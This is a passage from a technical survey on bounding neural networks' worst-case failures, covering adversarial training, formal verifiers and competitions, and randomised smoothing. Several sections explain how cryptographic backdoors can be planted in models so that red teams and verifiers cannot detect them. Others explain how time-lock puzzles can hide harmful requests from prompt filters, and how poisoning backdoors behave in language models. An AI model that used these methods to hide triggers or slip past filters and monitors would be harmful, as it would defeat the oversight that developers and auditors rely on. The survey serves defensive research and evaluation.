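Suppose a model has ten failures that each have a 10 per cent chance of being found in one run of an attack, and ten others that each have a 0.01 per cent chance. A hundred runs will almost certainly find all of the first group, but on average only 0.1 failures from the second. If training removes exactly the failures found, about half remain, but another hundred runs have only a 9 per cent chance of finding any of them. In practice, correcting one answer also changes others and can create new failures.

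Early adversarial training showed this effect. Bubeck and colleagues recount that networks trained against single-step gradient attacks became fairly robust to them, but attacks that took several steps still broke the networks. Training against the stronger attacks then made networks more robust.

Comparisons with the exact optimum give less support to the idea that the remaining failures are harder to find. Tjeng and colleagues observed that PGD succeeded less often on networks trained to withstand larger changes, even when the nearest failure was equally far away. But they also let PGD start anywhere within the larger allowed region, which made a random start less likely to land near a close failure, so training may not be the cause. These networks were also trained to improve a certified bound, not against attacks. Two thirds of the networks that Marro and Lombardi tested were adversarially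 trained, and the distances found by attacks closely tracked the exact distances for every type of training.

Two theoretical results also suggest that training will leave some failures behind. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether any choice of weights makes a ReLU network robust around a single input is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. This class contains NP and is probably larger, which would make it harder in the worst case to make a network robust than to attack it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, construct a task where a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. But a learning method that uses only statistical averages over the data, as most standard methods do, needs exponentially many of these averages to find one. Both results show that removing failures is hard, but the failures that remain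 could still be easy to find.

Networks can be deliberately trained to have failures that standard attacks miss. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks for *SoundnessBench*, which tests whether verifiers wrongly declare networks safe. They trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen inputs, while adversarial training corrected its answers at nearby inputs that an attack found. These goals conflicted, and correcting the latest inputs often undid earlier corrections, so they trained on inputs from several recent rounds at once. They discarded every planted failure that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden failures in 26 networks. Because the failures were planted deliberately, the benchmark does not estimate how often ordinary adversarial training leaves similar ones.

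Zhou and colleagues had to limit how strongly the network preferred the wrong answer at the planted inputs, because a stronger preference made the failures easier for attacks to find. In networks like these, severe failures may therefore be easier to find than marginal ones, which would help an evaluator looking for the worst-case input.

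## Failures hidden on purpose with cryptography

The failures planted for SoundnessBench were hidden only from the attacks that its designers tried. Under certain assumptions, cryptography can hide a failure from every fast method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. NP-hardness is not enough, because it implies only that some hard instances exist. Someone hiding a failure has to generate hard instances at will and know their solutions.

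### Hard instances on demand

A problem is hard on average if there is a fast way to generate random instances on which every fast algorithm nearly always fails. An NP-hard problem can still be easy on average. For example, fast algorithms find satisfying assignments for almost all random 3SAT formulas with three clauses per variable.

Cryptography relies on one-way functions. These are easy to compute, but given the output for a random input, no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Computing 1,009 × 2,003 = 2,021,027 by hand takes a minute, whereas finding the factors by trial division requires trying 169 primes. Each extra digit in the primes makes the multiplication slightly longer and the trial division about ten times as long. Better factoring methods exist, but no published one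 could factor the product of two random 300-digit primes on today's computers, although whoever chose the primes already knows the factors.

The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could invert every candidate, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP guarantees that one-way functions exist.

In the earlier password example, an evaluator with the weights could read the password off them. Login systems avoid this by storing only a one-way function's output for each password. The system can still recognise the right password, but a thief who copies the file cannot recover a long random password from it. Digital signatures go further, because anyone can check a signature with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

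### A trainer who keeps a key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it use a secret key to change a few details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

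The meaning of "undetectable" depends on what the bank can see. If the bank can only query the classifier, "undetectable" means that no fast method can tell the backdoored classifier from the original. A trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if one-way functions exist. Even a tester who has the weights cannot find an input on which the two classifiers differ, but may still notice that something is wrong because the construction leaves the backdoor's mechanism visible.

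Undetectability is a much stronger property when the tester has the weights. It means that no fast method can guess noticeably better than chance whether the trainer was honest, even with the complete network and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for networks with one hidden layer, where the first-layer weights are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

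For hidden units that compute cosines, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For ReLUs, it assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutual friends hidden in an otherwise random friendship graph, a problem known as planted clique. Developers usually train every layer by gradient descent, and whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training is an open question.

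### What a red team can still find

Both guarantees compare the backdoored model with a clean one, which may have failures of its own. For example, a gradient step finds failures in most random networks, and a backdoor does not make those harder to find. But a red team cannot find the failures that the backdoor adds or infer from its results that they exist.

Suppose the clean model's failure score never exceeds 0.1, while the key holder can push the backdoored model's score to 1 from any starting input. Except with negligible probability, every fast search finds a score of at most 0.1 on either model, although the true maxima differ by a factor of 10. This is again a gap problem, but here the trainer can generate hard instances at will. The obstacle is limited computing time rather than the missing information that limits query-only search.

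Backdoors that are undetectable from the weights also limit certified bounds. A sound verifier never certifies that a backdoored model is free of failures. If a fast verifier also regularly certified clean models from the same training procedure, it could be used to detect the backdoors. A fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify almost all the clean models, even if they are perfectly robust.

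### Filters around a language model

Many developers place a smaller model in front of a language model to screen out harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no such filter can work. Their main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computation to solve.

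The original puzzle, from 1996, asks the solver to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number $N$. Starting from 2 with $N=77$, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that $77=7\times11$ has a shortcut. Ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and only the remainder of this exponent after division by $(7-1)\times(11-1)=60$ matters. That remainder is 4, and $2^4=16$. With a large $N$ and a billion squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but anyone who doesn't know the factors of $N$ apparently has to do the squarings one after another.

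In the proof, such a puzzle conceals a harmful request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and a much faster filter does not, so the filter cannot tell these prompts from harmless ones. The word "impossibility" in the title covers the following situation:

- The theorem constructs a model with this weakness. It does not show that any existing model has it.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. A filter that spent as much computation could solve the puzzle itself.
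- The filter's designers can query the model, but the filter has no access to the weights when it is in use.
- The harmless prompts are varied. If there were only a short list of them, the filter could reject everything else.

If the model cooperates with the attacker, the limit extends to every polynomial-time filter, however slow the model is. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist if the model and the attacker share a secret key. If the attacker instead uses a public key that the filter also knows, it assumes that public-key encryption exists.

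A second filter on the output can catch plainly harmful text no matter how the attacker disguised the request. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, even those that run longer than the model. This limit applies only when the harm is hard to judge, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that auditors should have access to a model's weights. They could then look for the mechanism directly, although the random-feature networks of Goldwasser and colleagues show that inspecting the weights does not always reveal it.

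### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a trigger in advance may still recognise it when someone uses it. In the backdoor based on digital signatures, a defender who locates the signature check in the weights can run it on every incoming input and block those that pass, even though they still cannot produce such an input themselves.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible in general. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

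1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

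The random draw is essential. If the attacker knew the trigger when choosing the clean function, they could swap the clean and backdoored functions, and no defender could do better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited computation can relearn the function from random labelled inputs and predict its output on the suspicious input. The sample seldom includes inputs that trigger a rare backdoor, so the prediction usually matches the clean function's output. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the model.

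How well this works depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender uses about 200,000 examples per prediction, so each sample has at most a 20 per cent chance of including an affected input. With enough repetitions, the proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5 per cent. In general, reliable detection is possible exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

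The relearning step can take exponential time, but if a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, detection is fast too. For some classes, such as decision trees, detection is even faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes/no questions, and a backdoor that affects few random inputs has to involve a long path in either the clean or the backdoored tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input follows a path of 30 or more questions with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. The defender therefore only has to flag inputs that follow unusually long paths.

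Fast detection fails for general circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no fast method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, even a defender who has the full circuit and the trigger cannot do noticeably better than random guessing. Large ReLU networks can simulate such circuits, so no fast detector works for all such networks either.

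### Does ordinary training produce such failures?

All the backdoors so far require someone to tamper with the weights or the random numbers. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, but they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed a theoretical edge case. But that flaw was already in working code, and nobody has shown that ordinary training puts a comparable one into a model.

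There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples they add to the data. Training cannot install a rule for which inputs are triggers if that rule is too hard to learn. If training does teach the model the rule, then the training procedure is a fast way to learn it, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure to recover it.

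Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem. The same reasoning suggests that a model will not accidentally learn a cryptographic trigger rule from its data during ordinary training.

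This result is less useful to a red team than to a defender who has already seen an attack. The reconstruction needs labelled examples of triggers, and a red team looking for an unknown failure has none. If the trigger is a fixed password, for instance, one example reveals it, but guessing it without any may be hopeless.

### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also change the model to disable a trigger without knowing what the trigger is. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which replaces the model's answer with the average of its answers on slightly altered copies of the input. For a model with one input $x$ and a score between 0 and 1, smoothing could average the score over the interval from $x-1$ to $x+1$. Moving $x$ by 0.1 replaces a twentieth of this interval, so the average changes by at most 0.05, even if someone designed the model maliciously.

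Averaging protects only against changes that are small compared with its width. A wider average also makes the model's correct answers less reliable, and an attacker who knows the width can plan to use larger changes.

Further training is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever loss function is used. A client could instead demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. To exclude backdoors hidden in the random numbers used in training, the client would also have to supply those numbers or verify how the trainer generated them. Proving that the training was done correctly takes much more computation than the training alone, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

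When a function is close to linear or polynomial, fast methods can query a suspect model and compute an answer that is usually correct, without determining whether the model has a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues attribute these methods to parallel work by Goldwasser and others.

### Could the assumptions fall?

AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, but most of the assumptions behind these theorems are unaffected.

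| Result | Main assumption | Affected by the 2026 findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor hidden from queries | One-way functions | No |
| Backdoor hidden in the weights, cosine units | Worst-case lattice problems | No |
| Backdoor hidden in the weights, ReLUs | Planted clique | No reported effect |
| No fast prompt filter | Time-lock puzzles | Only some puzzles based on RSA |
| No fast run-time detection for circuits | Obfuscation | Unclear |

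A single signature scheme can be broken without disproving the general assumption that one-way functions exist. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Signature schemes can be built from any one-way function, so a malicious trainer could switch to another scheme. However, anyone able to forge a broken scheme's signatures could use a backdoor already planted with that scheme. If every one-way function were broken, trainers could no longer hide failures this way, but P could still differ from NP, in which case the worst-case limits would still hold.

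The lattice assumption came under closer scrutiny in November, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. The backdoor for cosine networks relies on unstructured lattices. A group of cryptographers assessed the findings in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. CIRG estimates that, even against the structured lattices in current standards, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

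The RSA findings matter for time-lock puzzles because an RSA key contains a product of two primes, like the number $N$ in the original puzzle, and anyone who can factor $N$ can take the shortcut. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to factor 1024-bit keys and forge signatures with less computation, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. A puzzle maker can therefore choose a larger $N$. Some proposed puzzles do not use RSA, and the filter theorem needs only one kind of puzzle to be secure.

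On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so RSA puzzles with larger keys may or may not be affected. They said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Those standards can be secure only if one-way functions exist.

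The obfuscation assumption is harder to judge. The best-known construction, from 2021, depends partly on elliptic curves, part of the older mathematics that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If the undisclosed weaknesses extend to those curves, the proof that fast run-time detection is impossible for general circuits would need a different kind of obfuscation.

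## Bounding the worst case from above by verification

No fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation for every network, but an evaluator can still prove how good an approximation is for one network. Suppose an attack finds an input with failure score $a>0$, and a verifier proves an upper bound $U$ on the score. The highest score lies between $a$ and $U$, so the attack has reached at least $a/U$ of it. With $a=0.3$ and $U=0.4$, that is at least 75 per cent.

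This ratio is a proved approximation factor for that network and that set of allowed inputs. The hardness results do not rule it out, because they apply to ratios guaranteed in advance. On another network, the same methods may return bounds of 0.3 and 1, or run out of time.

For minimum distortion, the two methods reverse roles, so the certified radius is a lower bound on the true value and the attack's distance is an upper bound. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies edits that remove a skill from a model, and it gives both bounds for every radius.

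### Interval bounds

The simplest way to obtain $U$ is to carry a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, ignoring how the values depend on one another. The eight-clause block from Soltanalian, which has three inputs, 32 ReLUs and a maximum of 7/3, shows how loose this makes the bound.

Each literal is between 0 and 1, so a literal unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell-1/2)$ outputs at most 1/2 and adds at most 1/3 to the score. The overflow unit outputs between 0 and 2/3 and has weight −1, so in the best case it subtracts nothing. Each clause therefore contributes at most $3\times\tfrac13-0=1$, and the bound for eight clauses is 8.

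This bound is valid but more than three times the maximum. It treats $x_1$ as true in four clauses and false in the other four. It also treats all three literals of a clause as fully true for the literal units but mostly false for the overflow unit.

### The linear relaxation of a ReLU

A tighter method keeps track of the inputs and gives up accuracy only at the ReLUs. When the sum $z$ entering a ReLU can lie anywhere from −1/2 to 1/2, the smallest triangle containing the ReLU's graph over that range has corners at (−1/2, 0), (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The method relaxes the ReLU by allowing any point in this triangle, including those off the graph. Linear inequalities describe the triangle, so linear programming can find the highest score they permit. Every actual input satisfies these inequalities, so that score is a certified bound.

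For a literal unit, the top side of the triangle is $(z+1/2)/2=\ell/2$. With output weight 2/3, the unit adds at most $\ell/3$, and the three literals of a clause add at most their average $L$. The overflow unit counts against the score, so the linear program makes its output as small as the triangle permits. The lower sides of a triangle follow the ReLU exactly, which leaves

$$L-\mathrm{ReLU}(L-\tfrac13)=\min(L,\tfrac13)$$

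per clause. If all inputs are 1/2, every $L$ is 1/2 and every clause contributes 1/3. The bound for the block is therefore 8/3. The actual score at that input is −4/3.

The same calculation gives $m/3$ for every formula with $m$ clauses, satisfiable or not, so an evaluator learns nothing about satisfiability from the relaxation and could write down its result without solving it. Even so, $m/3$ is at most 8/7 times the true maximum, because some assignment always satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. Håstad's theorem implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor if P ≠ NP.

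Linear programs become slow on large networks, so most current verifiers instead use bound propagation, which keeps only one line above and one line below each ReLU and substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the inputs. A flat lower line for each overflow unit gives a bound of 4 for the block, while a lower line with slope 1 gives 8/3, as good as the linear program's bound. CROWN, a widely used method, picks slopes by a simple rule, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

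### Branch and bound

A verifier can tighten its bound by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. In the block, splitting an input at 1/2 determines whether each of its eight literal units is on or off, so the relaxation becomes exact at those units.

| Inputs split at 1/2 | Regions | Highest bound in any region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8/3 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 8/3 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 4 | 7/3 |

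The first split does not help. In the half where $x_1$ is at least 1/2, the relaxation allows $x_1=1$, which makes four clauses true. Leaving the other two inputs at 1/2 still gives the remaining four clauses 1/3 each.

In the quarter where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least 1/2 after the second split, the best choice sets both to 1, which makes six clauses true. The other two clauses reduce to $x_3$ and $\lnot x_3$. Together they contribute $x_3/3+(1-x_3)/3=1/3$, for a total of 7/3. The other quarters are symmetric to this one.

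Solving seven linear programs thus proves that no input scores above 7/3. Every corner of the input cube reaches this score, so the attack's score equals the certified bound and the proved factor is 1. For the satisfiable version of the block, the first bound of 8/3 is already exact, and the remaining work is to find the input (0, 0, 0) that attains it.

The number of regions can grow exponentially. Twenty separate copies of the unsatisfiable block have a maximum of 46⅔ and a first bound of 53⅓. Splitting two inputs of a copy lowers the bound by only 1/3, so to prove that no input scores above 50, the verifier must split ten copies this way in every final region. That takes at least $4^{10}$ regions, or about a million. With forty copies and a threshold of 100, it takes about a trillion. A verifier that treated the copies as independent would need only seven linear programs per copy.

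### The convex relaxation barrier

The 2019 paper *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* examined how much verifiers could gain from better relaxations alone. It solved the linear program with the triangle relaxation to optimality, which gives the best bound available to any method that relaxes each ReLU separately. On most networks, a large gap remained between this bound and the results of attacks, which suggested that the fast methods of the time were already close to a limit.

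Verifiers have since passed this limit by splitting the problem into cases or adding cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that involves several units and that every real input satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For the block, "the total score is at most 7/3" would be a perfect cutting plane, though finding it is as hard as solving the problem. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines case splitting and cutting planes with bound propagation on graphics processors.

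### What verifiers solve today

An annual competition measures progress in verification. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools, and its main track contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

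| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Random 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, and verifying some of their properties originally took days. In 2026 the winner solved every instance within 116 seconds, and many in about two seconds.

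Network size is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its instances allow changes to only a single pixel. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the last two benchmarks in the table and left out instances that a basic bound could verify, so the solved fractions do not generalize to all networks.

The 3SAT benchmark encodes random formulas with up to 100 variables, using an encoding similar to the one in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 instances. Two others found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable instances but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. Random formulas of this size are easy for SAT solvers, so the benchmark does not test the hard cases that the theorems concern.

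SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows what branching adds. It runs a gradient attack and then bound propagation, without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, partly because it solved nothing on several benchmarks. Still, a basic attack finds most of the failures that the best verifier finds, but most proofs need more than a basic bound.

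Complete verifiers also find failures that attacks miss. In the competition's version of SoundnessBench, which contains failures planted to escape gradient attacks, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and SuperSimple found none.

### Can an evaluator trust the verifier?

A verifier is a large program that may contain bugs, and a wrong "safe" verdict is harder to expose than a wrong "unsafe" one. Anyone can check an "unsafe" verdict by running the claimed counterexample through the network, but the competition rejects a "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample.

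The vision transformer results show the weakness of this rule. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample, so even a tool that always answered "safe" would have scored well. ACT may have found better bounds, but it also gave ten invalid answers on other benchmarks.

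Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid the problem by constructing networks whose robustness they can prove by hand. One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same sum $s$ with different biases, and outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s+c),\qquad b>c.$$

This difference is never negative, because a larger input to a ReLU never gives a smaller output. A relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately can still allow negative values. For example, if $s$ ranges from −1 to 1, $b=0.1$ and $c=0$, the triangle relaxation allows −0.45. Adding many such pairs makes an instance hard to verify without changing the right answer.

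Another construction maps the whole allowed region to a single point, then passes that point through an arbitrarily large network. The output is constant, but a verifier that does not detect this may have to analyse the large network. Tests of five leading verifiers on such instances exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug.

The tolerance problems arise because proofs usually concern exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A score very close to the threshold can fall on either side of it depending on the order of the additions. Since 2026, the competition has accepted a counterexample as proof of a violation only if it meets the specification with no tolerance in a fixed software environment. The organisers eventually want to require proofs of safety that a separate program can check. Such a proof may have to cover every region of the search, so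 it can be very long.

### Certified limits for a power grid

In some applications the score measures a physical quantity, and zero means no violation. For example, grid operators must repeatedly choose generator settings that meet demand at low cost without overloading lines or exceeding voltage limits. A neural network can approximate the solution quickly, but its settings may violate these limits. The failure score is the size of the violation.

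A test set shows the largest violation among the demand patterns tested. A certified bound covers every pattern in a continuous range, so it is never lower than the test-set maximum and may be much higher. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures and uses the second in training. At each training step, bound propagation estimates the worst violation over the whole range, and the training reduces this estimate along with the ordinary prediction error. On grids with 57 to 793 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and consumers connect), this substantially lowered the verified worst case.

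The choice of outputs made this possible. A network that predicts only generator settings needs an iterative solver to compute the rest of the grid's state, and bound propagation cannot pass through that solver. Giraud and colleagues therefore also trained networks that predict every voltage directly. Each limit then depends on only a few outputs, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the output layer. However, these networks are larger, and their predictions may not balance supply and demand exactly.

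### How far verification reaches towards language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because attention multiplies uncertain numbers together. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear upper bound on their product is $q-k+1$. At $q=1$ and $k=-1$, this bound is 3, although the product is −1. A second valid bound, $k-q+1$, is exact at that point but equals 3 at the opposite corner, $q=-1$ and $k=1$, where the product is also −1.

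*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines two bounds, $A$ and $B$, by writing the smaller one as $A-\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$, which existing methods for ReLUs can handle. This improved precision on most of 1,400 tasks, but the models were small sentiment classifiers. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is at a very early stage.

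Tighter bounds take much more computation. Ataei reports that bounding a single attention computation takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds with CROWN and a median of 10 seconds with a semidefinite certificate.

Verifiers can also analyse parts of a language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the 2019 language model GPT-2 and the simpler networks that researchers substitute for its layers to make them interpretable. For each layer, they bounded the largest difference between the original and the substitute when words are replaced by synonyms. An attack gave the lower bound, and a verifier gave the upper bound.

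Such results extend to the whole model only if the possible outputs of each block fit inside the set of inputs that the verifier covered for the next block. For one of the middle layers, the covered set was still about five times too small.

The competition's text benchmark uses small filters whose input is 30 numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. In each instance, the verifier must determine whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in a box around several paraphrases of one sentence. The winner proved that it does in 418 of the 1,080 instances and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a proof does not cover paraphrases outside the box.

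Nobody has certified a useful bound on the worst output of a current chatbot over all prompts of realistic length. One obstacle is the model's size. Another is that the failure score usually depends on a second model that judges long texts, so a verifier would have to bound that model as well.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can make a certificate easier to obtain by training for it. The simplest method computes interval bounds for each training example and penalises the network if they allow a wrong answer. The bounds are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can improve them. This training favours weights that leave few units undecided. Pure interval training lowers accuracy by a lot, so newer methods combine this penalty with one based on attacks.

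Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained with such a mixture. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The table shows four of the six networks.

| Images, largest change per pixel | Network | Correct without changes | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
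| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary classifiers label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the guarantee for tiny changes lowers accuracy by over ten percentage points. The guarantee at 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty.

The timeouts also leave the true share of robust images uncertain. Depending on how many of the undecided images are robust, it lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent in the first row and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent in the second. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't show which network is more robust, even though the standard network has the better certificate.

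Training for verifiability also helped with GPT-2's substitute networks, lowering the certified difference for one middle layer by about 90 per cent. Attacks on the retrained substitutes also found smaller differences, so the improvement extended beyond the bounds.

### Randomised smoothing

A different approach leaves the model's weights alone and changes how the model is used. Randomised smoothing is a version of the averaging that can disarm backdoors, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each copy of the input. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for classifiers smoothed in this way. The same argument applies to any score between 0 and 1. If the average at an input is $p$, then after a change of Euclidean length $r$ it is at most

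$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$.

Suppose $p=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.5$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$, and a change of length 0.5 can raise that value to at most −1.33, which corresponds to an average score of about 0.09. The calculation uses nothing about the model except $p$, so it works for networks far too large for other verifiers.

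The certificate covers the averaged system, not the original model, so it does not contradict the hardness results. If the original model fails only in a tiny region, averaging dilutes the failure, but anyone who uses the model without the noise can still encounter it.

The guarantee has other costs:

- Every answer requires many runs of the model. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is about $2.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies it is still only $3.8\sigma$.
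- More noise gives larger radii but less accurate answers.
- The guarantee is weak when every input may change a little. A small colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. The radius of 0.5 in the example covers changes of only about 2/255 per value.

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so prompts require another method. In 2024, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on a prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, erasing 0 to 20 tokens from the end produces 21 versions, one of which is the original request. Erase-and-check therefore rejects the prompt if the filter flags the original request.

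If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly, reaching 166,751 for three insertions in a prompt of 100 tokens. More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt, and the guarantee does not cover requests that the filter misses even without any inserted tokens.

### Attacking is easier than choosing robust weights

Certified training often succeeds in practice, but choosing robust weights is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete in general, whereas attacking is only NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi explain the difference through the order of "there exists" and "for all". An attacker asks whether there exists a nearby input that the model gets wrong, while a developer asks whether there exist weights such that, for all nearby inputs, the answer stays right. Checking even one choice of weights is a full verification problem, so a proposed solution may be hard to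 confirm.

The theorem must restrict which weights count as valid, because otherwise a developer could set every weight to zero and get a perfectly robust network that gives the same answer for every input. The difficulty comes from combining robustness with other requirements, which is consistent with the accuracy losses in certified training.

Marro and Lombardi also show that a defender can reverse the asymmetry by acting when an input arrives. Their method, Counter-Attack, searches for the nearest input that the model labels differently and rejects the original if the distance between the two is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. If the search is exact, no attacker can change an accepted input's label by moving it at most $\varepsilon$.

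An attacker with a larger budget must now find an input that the model gets wrong and that has no differently labelled input within $\varepsilon$. This problem again combines "there exists" with "for all" and is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, while the defender's search is only NP-hard. But the defender has to run that search for every input, which is practical only for small networks. Replacing it with a fast attack saves time, but the defender may then accept an input because the attack missed a nearby change of label. A fast certified radius avoids that error but rejects some safe inputs.

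## What red-teaming can and cannot conclude

Without a certified bound, evaluators must judge a chatbot's worst behaviour from searches and samples. Both give direct evidence only about the inputs the evaluator tried. The conclusions an evaluator can draw about other inputs depend on how the tested inputs were chosen.

### The worst failure found is a lower bound

If a red team finds a prompt with a failure score of 0.3, the maximum score is at least 0.3. This holds whether the team found the prompt by gradient search or by luck, provided the score is correct. The maximum may still be 1, and for general networks, no fast search is guaranteed to get within any factor of the maximum unless P = NP.

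A search that finds no failures does not establish an approximation factor, because a highest score of 0 among the inputs tried is compatible with any maximum. It also does not establish the probability that the model is safe, which depends on how likely a failure was before the search and how likely the search was to find one if one existed.

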